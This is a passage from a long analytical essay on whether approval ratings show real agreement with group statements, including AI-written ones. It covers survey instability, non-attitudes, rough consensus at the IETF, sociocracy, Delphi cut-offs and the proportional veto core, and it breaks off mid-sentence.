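That last limitation makes the studies more useful for people who run trials of group statements, because it shows that answers can diverge even when participants face no real decision. Their answers diverged when they were asked separately what is right, what others should do, what they would choose for themselves and what the law should require. If a trial's only question is "do you personally agree with this statement?", participants answer something like the first of these questions and not the other three.

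### What changes when a choice becomes real

Moving from an approval rating to a binding choice usually changes three things at once. People see what they would give up, they judge a specific rule instead of a principle, and they become responsible for the result. Robinson cites this responsibility to explain why voters hesitate at the ballot box, where it is "on you to make the change" instead of on lawmakers.

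The studies above separate these causes only partly. In the payment experiments, the hypothetical question already states a price or asks for one, and the real version adds the requirement to pay. The food-labelling polls come closer to testing specificity, because the wording changed but there was still no binding vote. The carbon policy had the same cost and effect whether or not people thought their state had already joined, so neither cost nor specificity explains why they valued it so differently. The Nevada vote changed nearly everything at once, so although the fall in approval is striking, it is hard to tell what caused it.

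Organizers could separate the causes better by randomly giving people different versions of one proposal. Suppose a group has approved a statement that the town should make streets safer for children. The percentages here are invented:

| Version | Approval |
| --- | --- |
| The town should make streets near schools safer for children | 92% |
| The town should close Mill Road to cars for an hour each school morning | 74% |
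| The same, adding that drivers would need ten minutes longer | 66% |
| The same, adding that the council will do whatever the majority chooses | 60% |

In this example, making the rule specific accounts for 18 points of the fall, stating the cost for 8 and making the vote count for 6. For the vote to count, the council would have to intend to act on it. The order of the changes could matter, because people may take the ten-minute cost more seriously once they know the road might really close. With enough participants, organizers could test every combination of changes.

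Each kind of fall in approval would call for a different response. People who withdraw their approval when Mill Road is named never approved of closing it. Those who withdraw it on learning about the delay had approved without information they needed. It's harder to interpret people who withdraw it only when the vote becomes binding. They might be thinking properly for the first time, or they might have had no settled view. They might also still think closing the road is right but not want to be late for work.

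### Refusals that may be unreasonable

A binding choice usually gives better evidence about burdens than stated approval does, because people notice a burden more when they will bear it. Rawls's worry about the strains of commitment concerns agreements that people make before they notice the burdens. But a binding choice also gives people a stronger motive to favour themselves, and a self-interested refusal may fail Scanlon's test. It is therefore difficult to treat the binding choice as the better measure of what a person could reasonably reject.

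Driverless cars show how much stated approval and binding choices can differ. Suppose a car must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven people. Your chance of dying is ten in eleven if cars protect their passengers and one in eleven if they minimise casualties. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven they will be has a strong reason to prefer the rule that minimises casualties, and it's hard to see how buying a car would give them a sufficient reason to reject it.

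Scanlon's recent view, on which several people's equally serious reasons can add up, also seems to count against the passenger. But it doesn't quite settle the question, because people aren't equally likely to be in each position. A taxi driver is in a car all day, while someone else may always walk. A parent might also argue that a car they chose for their child should not kill that child. Someone would have to answer that argument, and a purchase likelihood of 19 out of 100 doesn't show whether anyone had it in mind.

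A person can refuse to buy the car without rejecting the rule. While self-protective cars are on sale, anyone who buys the other kind takes on a risk that their neighbours avoid. A person could consistently decline to do this alone and still support a law that binds everyone. Most participants didn't seem to support such a law, but some may have objected to government involvement rather than to the sacrifice. Under the law, someone who keeps their old car isn't breaking any principle about how driverless cars should behave.

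Payments also depend on how much money people have, which makes them less useful as evidence of reasonable rejection. Suppose a wealthy resident and a poor one both refuse to pay $20 a year to protect the town's water. The wealthy resident may prefer that others pay, while the poor one may need the money for food. Each refusal counts as one "no", but only the poor resident has an obvious case against the charge. For the same reason, a larger payment doesn't prove a stronger moral claim.

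A "no" that comes from status quo bias is weak evidence too. If people object to a carbon policy when it is new but would pay to keep it once it exists, much of their objection can't be about living under it. But a new rule can also disrupt plans that people made in good faith under the old one, such as buying a house they could afford only by accepting a long commute by car. Someone who did this has a reason to reject a sudden fuel tax, though perhaps not a gradual one.

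None of this makes the original rating better evidence that nobody objects. A rater with nothing at stake may judge more impartially, but may also fail to notice what the rule would do to them or to someone else. In the road example, some people might approve of the general statement but vote against closing Mill Road. Organizers could ask them whether they would accept the closure if it affected someone else's street. A driver who says yes may just want an exemption, but one who says no because the road is the only route to the hospital has identified a harm to anyone in an ambulance, including people who voted for the closure.

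## Whether approval lasts after time and reflection

Someone's rating can change even when the proposal, its cost and its consequences stay the same. Suppose a resident approves of closing Mill Road on Monday and opposes it two weeks later, having learned nothing new. If the council asks only once, it will count her as a supporter or an objector depending on the day, and it can't distinguish her from someone with a settled view. The council can address this by asking the same people again.

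### Opinions on laws that do not exist

An answer is a non-attitude if the person who gave it had no view on the matter before being asked. The clearest examples come from surveys about made-up laws. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that a third of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on a law the researchers had invented. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews this and similar research. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure laws, 26 to 31 percent offered an opinion.

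Some of these people had reasons for their answers. One of the obscure laws, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many respondents apparently thought it was a measure against inflation and supported it because they wanted lower inflation. Smith expects answers like these to be fairly consistent over time, because they come from a real attitude towards something else. Similarly, a woman who has never heard of data trusts might approve of a group statement in favour of "local data trusts for health records" because she likes her local clinic, and might approve again a month later for the same reason.

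People are much more likely to say they have no view when a survey offers that answer. In a 1978 survey that asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7 percent said "don't know" when the question didn't mention that answer, and 22.4 percent did when it was offered. The agreement scale in the Habermas Machine trials had a "neutral" answer but no "don't know".

Adding an option for people who don't take a side would help, but they decline for different reasons. Smith reports that in a 1956 election survey, about 60 percent of those who didn't take a side on an issue had no opinion, while about a third said they were not sure or that it depended. Someone who is torn may have a serious objection, so organizers should offer "I have no view" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

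### Why the same person gives different answers

The theory of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their first answers also predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better.

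Converse explained this with what he called a "black and white" model. Some people have a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random. If a share *s* of people have a fixed opinion and the rest effectively flip a coin each time, the share who give the same answer twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This equals 65 percent when *s* is 30 percent. Of every 100 people, the other 70 have no opinion, but 35 of them look consistent by chance.

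The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he accepted that a small number of people had changed their minds on those.

The overall percentages barely moved between interviews, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the turnover. Approval rates can also stay the same while people change their answers. Suppose 80 out of 100 people approve of a statement in March and 80 approve in April, but ten have switched in each direction. Then 30 people did not approve in at least one of the two months.

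Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed vague questions instead. Someone with a steady opinion may interpret a vague question differently each time. Achen estimated the effect of vagueness on Converse's data and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, lend this some support. They estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed people three times, and found that reliability was linked to features of the questions.

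Converse had already replied to a version of this objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it. So the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the issue. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the others had no opinion, since a vague question is probably harder for someone who hasn't followed the debate.

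Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third explanation, that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer questions using whichever ideas come to mind first. A tenant who has just read about evictions may support a rent cap. A week later, after talking to a brother who can't find a flat, she may oppose it because she worries that landlords will stop letting. She holds both considerations throughout. If this is right, a group statement that mentions evictions but not the shortage of flats will tend to get her approval, because it reminds her of evictions just before she rates it.

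Recent experiments suggest that people also change their answers for reasons other than learning something new. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two profiles, such as political candidates who differed in several ways. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent changed their answer. They had no time to learn anything new, and there was no sign that they remembered the first question.

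Jenke and King also rewrote four questions from a national election survey to modern standards, and found no reliable effect on how often people changed their answers. They conclude that people's answers vary because of an intrinsic randomness, even when they have real preferences and the question is a good one. That counts against Achen's explanation, but it means that an inconsistent answer is weak evidence that someone has no view. Many choices between invented candidates may be near-ties, though, so the 23 percent could be too high for a statement about one's own rent.

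The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Someone with no view needs information before their rating means much, and a vague statement needs redrafting. If a person is torn, organizers should ask about the considerations on each side. Randomness is the easiest to handle, because organizers can ask several times and take the more common answer.

### Moral judgements over a week or two

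Philosophers and psychologists often expect moral judgements to be steadier than opinions about topics such as foreign aid. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested this with dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people, nearly all in the UK, to rate six such acts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 49 percent of people changed their rating of a given act, and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share who crossed ranged from 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas.

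When 241 of these people came back for a third session, those who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. Both findings suggest that most of the changes didn't come from new reasons. However, people may not remember what changed their minds, and someone who is still thinking could change an answer twice.

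In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's judgments on dilemmas about killing one person to save five were about as stable as their responses to the more general statements in two moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are designed to be hard.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 participants after exclusions, people were almost perfectly consistent on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, they made their own more common choice 86 to 88 percent of the time.

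That figure is how often people made their more common choice, which differs from a retest rate, or how often answers from two sessions match. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten makes their more common choice 80 percent of the time, but their answers in two of those sessions chosen at random match only 64 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, people ranged from complete consistency to an even split.

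Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their usual weighting of factors such as years of life gained put the two patients close together. In the larger study, a confirmation window appeared after each choice, and people went back less than 2 percent of the time. An "Are you sure?" button on a rating form would therefore probably miss most of the answers people would reverse a week later.

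Approval of a group statement may last longer when the subject is a moral one. Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, followed attitudes towards 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as based on morality. A tenant who thinks evictions are morally wrong will probably give steadier ratings than one who merely finds a proposal sensible.

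### What unstable answers do to a unanimous group

Suppose that people rate a statement twice and 85 percent of them are on the same side both times. Assume that everyone has a true opinion, that each answer has the same chance *ε* of landing on the wrong side, and that errors are independent. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.85$$

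which gives an *ε* of about 8 percent. If five people all truly approve of a statement, the chance that all five say so is

$$(1-0.082)^5 \approx 0.65$$

In about a third of such groups, at least one person will appear not to approve although nobody objects.

The opposite mistake, missing a real objector, is rarer. If four people truly approve and the fifth truly objects, all five will appear to approve only about 6 percent of the time. On these assumptions, unanimous approval is decent evidence that no one in the group objects, but a single low rating is poor evidence that someone does. Asking the dissenter again would help a lot, because a real objector would repeat the low rating about 92 percent of the time, and a real approver only about 8 percent.

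But on Converse's model, the same 85 percent would mean that 70 percent of people have fixed opinions and 30 percent answer as if by flipping a coin. A random group of five would then have an 83 percent chance of including at least one person with no view, and unanimous approval would not show what that person would accept.

You can't tell these two cases apart from a single retest. If you ask four times, about 3 percent of people will split their answers evenly in the first case and about 11 percent in the second. In the kidney study, some people were perfectly consistent and others split almost evenly, which suggests that real answers often fall somewhere between the two cases.

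The calculation also leaves out errors that people repeat. Someone who overlooks the same sentence both times, or who agrees with everything, will give matching answers, so a high retest rate doesn't rule out a lot of acquiescence.

### Giving people reasons to reconsider

People can go two weeks without thinking about a statement. To test whether they would still approve of it after reflection, researchers have to give them something to consider.

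One way to test whether approval lasts is to argue with the people who gave it. In the 1990s, the political scientist James Gibson ran a "sober second thought" experiment in Russia. Interviewers asked people whether they would tolerate political activity by a group they strongly disliked, gave them arguments against whichever answer they had chosen, and asked again. The interviewers talked tolerant people into intolerance more easily than the reverse. Someone who tested only the intolerant people would have concluded that opinions were fairly firm.

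An organizer who wants to know whether approval of a group statement is firm should give approvers arguments against it and disapprovers arguments for it. If 20 percent of each group switches, people may just be giving way to the interviewer. A switch also doesn't show that the second answer is more thoughtful, since people may yield to a bad argument because they can't think of a reply on the spot.

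Deliberative polls give people more time and balanced material. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a weekend of discussion called America in One Room, and surveyed a control group on the same questions. About a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in their voting intentions and their actual votes, which the researchers attribute to greater civic engagement. This is good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have lasting effects, but people can become more engaged with politics without keeping the opinions they left with on a particular proposal.

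Gathering information and reflecting may change people's minds more than discussion does. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more during those activities than during the formal discussions. It also cites research in which people's views became less extreme when they had to explain, step by step, how a policy would work. Listing reasons for a view can have the opposite effect, because people mostly look for reasons that support what they already think.

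Li and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether a chatbot could help people reflect on policies. They recruited Americans online, and 1,173 completed the experiment in groups of three. Each person read a short, neutral introduction to one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale. Some then spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for either side. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again.

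| Seven minutes spent on | Changed their rating | Switched between for, neutral and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% |
| Reflecting alone in writing | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Watching an unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |

The video group is the most useful comparison because it shows how often people change their ratings without being prompted to reflect. About one person in six did so after watching something irrelevant. Compared with that group, the chatbot raised the share who changed by about 13 points, to 30 percent, and reflecting alone raised it by about 6 points.

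Reflecting alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did, and with less confidence in their own understanding. Organizers who only give participants quiet time to think before a final vote may therefore harden some people's positions.

After the second rating, the groups discussed the policy and everyone rated it a third time. By then, people in all three conditions had moved about the same distance from their first rating, on average between 0.7 and 0.8 points. The chatbot had mostly made changes happen earlier. Li and colleagues say they don't treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself, since it could come from careful thought or from unwanted steering by the AI. They take the similar shifts across conditions as a sign that the chatbot was not systematically steering people, which seems reasonable. The experiment took about half an hour, so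 it can't show which changes lasted.

### Tests for a genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a set of checks for the ratings that companies use to train AI systems. They distinguish non-attitudes from what they call constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. Both differ from mistakes caused by the rating task, such as misreading it, and from genuine preferences. A genuine preference should hold up when someone asks about the same thing in a different way. The checks would be easy to adapt to group statements:

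| What should stay consistent | How organizers could test it |
| --- | --- |
| Answers at different times | Ask for the same rating again two weeks later |
| Answers to different wordings | Show the person a paraphrase that commits them to the same things |
| Answers in a different order | Show the same drafts in another order |
| Answers on related questions | Ask about another proposal that depends on the same value |

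Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets and found ratings that failed them. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a request with nearly the same meaning. Across 281 comparisons of requests with equivalent meanings, 71 percent of rating pairs were within 15 points of each other, and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

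The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same exchange inconsistently, and classified 57 percent of them as non-attitudes. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so that figure doesn't apply to ratings in general. Some of the classifications are also debatable. People in that dataset often rated answers from several models side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve a lower score when it appears next to a better one.

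A person can also pass every test and still misunderstand the statement. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect people who consistently interpret a word differently from everyone else. For example, a landlord and a tenant may both approve of "fair rents" with different figures in mind, and each may give the same answer next month, whatever the wording or order of the questions.

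For answers that fail the tests, the researchers suggest different treatments, including leaving out non-attitudes or giving them less weight. That may suit a company training a reward model, though the researchers say it is unclear whether it would produce better ones. Leaving answers out is riskier when the aim is to find out whether anyone rejects a statement. In one of their datasets, the less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100, so excluding them would raise the average harm rating. Someone who approves of a statement one week and opposes it the next may be torn over a burden that the others haven't noticed, so organizers should talk to that person before discarding the ratings.

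### Stable answers and considered ones

In published trials of AI-written group statements, researchers appear never to have asked participants weeks later whether they still agreed with the text. Tessler and colleagues found that opinions on the issues had changed by the end of a session, but that doesn't show how long the change lasted. Their virtual citizens' assembly brought the same people back for three weekly sessions, which would have been a good opportunity to ask again about an earlier statement.

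Such a follow-up would be cheap and would show how many approvals were momentary, but not how many were well considered. A man who has always thought that the voting age should be 18, and has never heard an argument for 16, would give the same answer each time he was asked. In Converse's interviews, loyalty to a political party was far more stable than any opinion on policy, and people can keep a loyalty for decades without examining it. Mistakes can last too. In the choice blindness experiments, swapped answers still had some influence on people's opinions a week later.

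But a change of mind may be an improvement. Suppose a father approves of closing Mill Road in the mornings. Over the next two weeks he tries the walk from the nearest open street, and meets a neighbour whose daughter uses a wheelchair and needs to be dropped at the school gate. He now opposes the closure unless there is an exemption. On a retest, his first rating would appear unreliable, but his second is better evidence of what he could accept, because Scanlon's test concerns informed agreement.

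A third interview can help separate cases like this from random error. If the father changed his mind for a reason, he will probably repeat his second answer and should be able to explain the reason. If he was only wavering, his third answer could easily match his first.

Organizers could combine the two approaches by contacting everyone after two weeks and randomly choosing half of them to read the best arguments on both sides before rating the statement again. Suppose 85 percent approved at first, and two weeks later 83 percent of those who only rate it again approve, compared with 60 percent of those who read the arguments. Most of the drop in the second group would then be due to the arguments rather than the delay, and the organizers would need to find out which arguments had changed people's minds. If it was the point about the wheelchair, they could add an exemption to the statement.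 If it was a false rumour that the closure would last all day, they should correct it and ask again.

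## Procedures that ask for objections

The council could not have learned about the girl in the wheelchair from the father's rating of the Mill Road statement, whether he gave it a 2 or a 6. Someone would have had to ask him what was wrong with the closure. Some organizations routinely ask who objects and why instead of counting who agrees.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate. It has no formal membership, so nobody could say who could vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that rough consensus depends on whether a group has dealt with every objection, not on how many people agree.

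Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?", which tends to bring out only the serious objections. If they ask "Is everyone OK with choice A?", people will object to anything they find less than ideal. When someone objects, the chair should ask for reasons. The group may then change the proposal, persuade the objector, or decide that the problem is real but not worth fixing. In the last case, the chair can declare rough consensus despite the objection but has to explain why, and the objector can appeal.

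Suppose 100 people say a protocol is ready and five say it will cause congestion on the network. If nobody has answered the five, there is no consensus. Suppose instead that someone who has lost an argument recruits a hundred colleagues to post messages supporting him, and none of them has anything to add when the chair asks. The chair can still find rough consensus against the hundred. Resnick admits that the second case is controversial.

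He also doesn't count giving up as agreement. Someone who says "Forget it, do what you want" still has an unanswered objection, though they might well tick "somewhat agree" on a rating form. And if nobody objects to a proposal because nobody cares about it, that isn't consensus either.

This is fairly close to Scanlon's test, since an objection is judged by its reasons. But Resnick was describing an ideal, and he says many of the IETF's practices fall short of it.

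A recent dispute shows how the method can go wrong. It is over whether the IETF should publish a specification for using ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, on its own. The alternative is to combine it with an older method, so that recorded messages stay secret if one of the two turns out to be weak. When the working group considered taking up the draft in April 2025, 23 participants were in favour and six were against. One more preferred not to take it up but was okay with it if the others went ahead, an answer that an agreement scale can't record.

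Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs then held three final rounds of comment and found no consensus in the first. One critic later said that a revised draft had resolved his technical objections, and another's point about random numbers led to a new passage on security. A third critic, the cryptographer Tanja Lange, said that nobody had addressed any of her concerns.

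In July 2026 the chairs declared rough consensus. They wrote that raw counts don't establish consensus, but put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the consensus decision was defensible, but he objects that outsiders can't check how the chairs picked the experts or why they considered each objection answered.

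Appeals didn't settle that. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who opposed the draft, complained to the IETF's steering group, the IESG. In its reply, filed under the title *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no failures of process by the officials who had already handled his complaint, and declined to address the adoption decision directly. The Internet Architecture Board denied a later appeal. According to a clarification quoted in a mailing-list post, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the board did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. This is much weaker than finding that the objections had good answers.

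Asking for objections improved the draft in ways that a vote of 23 to 6 could not have. However, the conclusion that the objections had been answered was still the judgement of a few people, and it was no easier to verify than an approval rate.

### Consent rounds and resistance scores

The Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed sociocracy, a way of running organizations in which a group adopts a proposal when no member objects to it. The proposal only has to be good enough for now and safe enough to try. *Dynamic Governance Summary* (Mattison, 2008) gives the question that each member answers in turn: "Do you have any paramount objections to this proposal?" If anyone says yes, the group records the objection, reworks the proposal and asks again.

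Sociocracy For All, which publishes guides to the method, explains why asking for objections lets more proposals through than asking for agreement. Its example is a picky vegetarian who would never cook Brussels sprouts but will eat them if someone else cooks them. The sprouts are outside her preferences but within her "range of tolerance", while meat is outside both. On an agreement scale, she might tick "disagree" for both dinners.

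Members can't object for just any reason. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* defines an objection as a reason to think a decision would do harm, and connects this to the group's aim. According to Sociocracy 3.0's *The Principle of Consent*, authority then lies with reasoned arguments, whereas under unanimity it lies with whoever decides to block.

Accepting only objections based on a group's aim works better for an organization with a shared purpose than for a town. It also differs from Scanlon's test, which counts personal complaints. A nurse who would have to work every Christmas has a strong personal complaint, but a hospital using this rule could dismiss it because the ward might treat its patients just as well if she did.

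The method also treats consent and objection unequally. Sociocracy.info points out that nobody asks people why they consent, and that whether an objection is "paramount" is subjective, since hardly anyone would hold out over one they considered minor. The generous nurse would therefore consent without anyone finding out what she was giving up.

In systemic consensing, people score how strongly they resist each proposal, usually from 0 (no resistance) to 10 (unacceptable). They also score the option of changing nothing. The proposal with the lowest total wins. yunity, a group that has used the method, says that it selects the outcome most people can live with. Here are invented scores from five people:

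| | Scores | Total | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close Mill Road in the mornings | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower the speed limit | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Change nothing | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 | 32 | 8 |

The closure wins even though one person finds it unacceptable and everyone could probably live with the lower speed limit. The article *Systemic Consensing* notes that the method is equivalent to score voting, because minimizing total resistance is the same as maximizing total support. The scores are still more useful than agreement ratings if organizers publish the highest score as well as the total. But someone who mildly prefers the closure can exaggerate by giving both alternatives a 10.

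### Delphi panels and their cut-offs

In a Delphi study, a panel, usually of experts, rates statements anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the panellists see a summary of everyone's ratings, often with reasons, and can revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and medical researchers now use it for tasks such as writing guidelines.

Most of these studies define consensus as agreement above a cut-off, often between 70 and 80 percent, though no figure is standard. Some also limit dissent. One rule, common in research on what clinical trials should measure, requires at least 70 percent of the panel to rate an item from 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale and fewer than 15 percent to rate it from 1 to 3. This rule is better than a bare approval rate, but a statement could still pass on a panel of 100 if 14 people rated it from 1 to 3.

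A panel can also reach consensus because dissenters leave. Suppose the cut-off is 75 percent and 70 of 100 panellists agree. If ten dissenters get tired of being outvoted and drop out, agreement rises to 78 percent without anyone changing their mind.

### The proportional veto core

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical way to protect minorities when a group chooses among AI-written statements. They argue that the Schulze method, the ranked-choice rule in the Habermas Machine, easily lets a slight majority override everyone else. Their alternative lets each subgroup veto a share of the drafts proportional to its size.

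Let *T* be a group within an electorate of *n* people. The group blocks a draft if there is a set *S* of other drafts that every member of *T* prefers to it, and

$$\text{share of all drafts that are in } S > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

The **proportional veto core** is the set of drafts that no group can block. For example, 30 percent of the people can block a draft if they all agree that more than 70 percent of the drafts are better than it.

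Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with 100 people and three options, which could be plans for Mill Road:

| | 60 people | 40 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Close it all day | Close it for an hour |
| Middle | Close it for an hour | Leave it open |
| Worst | Leave it open | Close it all day |

A majority vote would close the road all day. But the 40 people all prefer the other two plans, which are 67 percent of the options. They need more than 60 percent to block a plan, so they can block the all-day closure. Everyone together can block leaving the road open, because everyone prefers the one-hour closure. The 60 people can't block the one-hour closure, because they prefer only one of the three plans to it, which is 33 percent of the options, and they need more than 40 percent. The one-hour closure is therefore the only plan in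 the core.

If the minority had 30 members instead of 40, they could block a statement only if they preferred more than 70 percent of the options to it, and they could block nothing. By the same arithmetic, one person in a group of five can block a draft only if she prefers more than 80 percent of the drafts to it. She can therefore block her three least favourite of 16 drafts. Members of a Habermas Machine group rank only four drafts, which is too few for her to block any.

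Being in the core also depends on how a draft compares with the others. If a participant finds all 16 drafts intolerable, one of them still wins. She can also use her veto against drafts she could easily live with. A draft can therefore be in the core even if someone rejects it, because its place there shows only that no group agrees on enough preferred alternatives to veto it.

The guarantee depends on which drafts the model writes. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and an insult to some minority the rest of the time. Even a small minority can block the insult. But if half the drafts were insulting, a minority of 10 percent could block at most the worst tenth, so it could not block most of the insults. Chooi and colleagues say the choice of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

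To find a draft in or near the core, they collect many drafts, pick people at random, and have each strike out the remaining draft they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts needed doesn't grow with the population, but it can be large. Their formula requires nearly 11,000 drafts for a 95 percent guarantee that groups would need at least 10 extra percentage points of preferred drafts to block the winner, so the people who go first would have to find their least favourite among thousands.

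A much smaller sample was enough in a simulation by Chooi and colleagues. They had a language model play 100 people and rank 100 statements on each of six topics, then used different voting rules to choose a winner from only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. They measured each winner's distance from the core, the set of statements that no group would block, as the extra margin needed to stop every group from blocking it. On abortion, the average distance was below 0.1 percentage points for a veto-based rule, 1.1 for the Schulze method, and 8.7 for choosing the statement ranked first most often. A statement picked at random averaged 6.1.

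The Schulze method did slightly worse than the veto-based rule. The problem was bigger when a language model wrote the common-ground statement itself for simulated conservative voters. On abortion, those statements were 11 to 28 points from the core, depending on what information the model had about the voters. All the voters were simulated, so these results show how the rules behave, but nobody knows yet whether real people would find the winners easier to accept.

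The core isn't a complete voting rule either. Ianovski and Kondratev show that it is often large, containing half the options on average when many voters rank a few options at random. They also show that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences, and that a computer can find such a misreport fairly quickly.

### Voting on rival statements

*Generative Social Choice* proposes a simpler safeguard called "trust, but verify". Before adopting a set of AI-written statements in a high-stakes setting, organizers would have participants vote on those statements alongside statements written by other participants. They would reject the set if a large enough group preferred the same participant-written statement, which is the paper's usual test of fairness. They could then run the process again, or pick a set that passes the test against the statements people had voted on. The final decision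 would rest on participants' votes even if the language model had failed badly.

This helps people object, because someone who can't say what is missing from a draft may recognise it in another person's version. But with five statements for 100 people, it takes 20 people to reject the set, so 19 people with the same well-founded complaint could not do so. The test also misses any objection that no written statement expresses. The abortion trial did not include this step.

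### When nobody objects

Suppose organizers ask *n* randomly chosen people whether they object, and nobody does. If a share *p* of the population would object, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives the largest share that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

That is 3 percent for 100 people and 1 percent for 300. In a town of 50,000 adults, 1 percent is 500 people. The approximation is poor for tiny samples. The exact figure for a group of five is 45 percent, so the absence of objections from five people shows very little about whether anyone else would object.

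The limit assumes that everyone who objects would say so. If only half of them would, it doubles to about 6/*n*. A bigger sample lowers the limit but doesn't make objectors more willing to speak, so it is worth spending money on how the question is asked as well as on more respondents.

### A study that would test non-rejection

No published trial of AI-written statements seems to have combined the precautions the evidence supports. A study of Mill Road could combine them with 1,200 randomly chosen residents and three short sessions.

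In the first session, everyone writes a paragraph about traffic near the school and answers a few specific questions, such as how long any closure should last. A week later, each person reads one of two equally polished AI-written drafts. One proposes closing the road for an hour each school morning, and the other keeping it open with a lower speed limit. Half the people also read a counter-statement by a resident who disagrees with the draft. Half are also told how the plan would inconvenience them personally, for example "You would drive ten minutes longer on school mornings." Each of these assignments is random and independent.

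Everyone then rates the draft on the usual seven-point scale and also answers the question: "Could you live with this as the rule?" The answers are "yes", "no", "I can't decide" and "I have no view". People who say no explain what the rule would do to them or to someone else, and what they would change. People who say yes also give a reason, which corrects the imbalance criticized on Sociocracy.info. Half the sample rates the draft first and half answers the question first, in case one answer influences the other. Two weeks later, interviewers show everyone the main objections with the best replies, and ask for both the rating and the answer again.

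| Part | What it adds | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own view first | A record of what people thought before reading a draft | About ten minutes each, and some people may defend what they wrote |
| Two drafts | An estimate of how far the text itself shapes answers | Half as many people for each draft |
| Counter-statement | Points that the draft leaves out | More reading, and it may sway people as a draft can |
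| Personal cost | Objections from people who hadn't realised they would lose | Accurate details about each person, and perhaps more self-interested answers |
| Invitation to object | The reasons behind a refusal | Someone has to read and assess hundreds of reasons |
| Second interview | Evidence of which refusals last | Two more weeks, and people who drop out |

The counter-statement isn't an exact reverse of the draft, so it can't correct for yes-saying. But the question about living with the rule has its own answer options, which should reduce yes-saying.

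With 600 people on each side of a comparison, the study could estimate the effect of stating the cost to within about 4 percentage points, if around 15 percent refuse. It would be less precise about rare objections, because only 150 people would see a particular draft with both the counter-statement and the cost. Even if none of them refused, as many as 2 percent of the town might still refuse.

The most useful result would be a comparison of the two questions. Suppose that out of every 100 people who can decide, the answers are:

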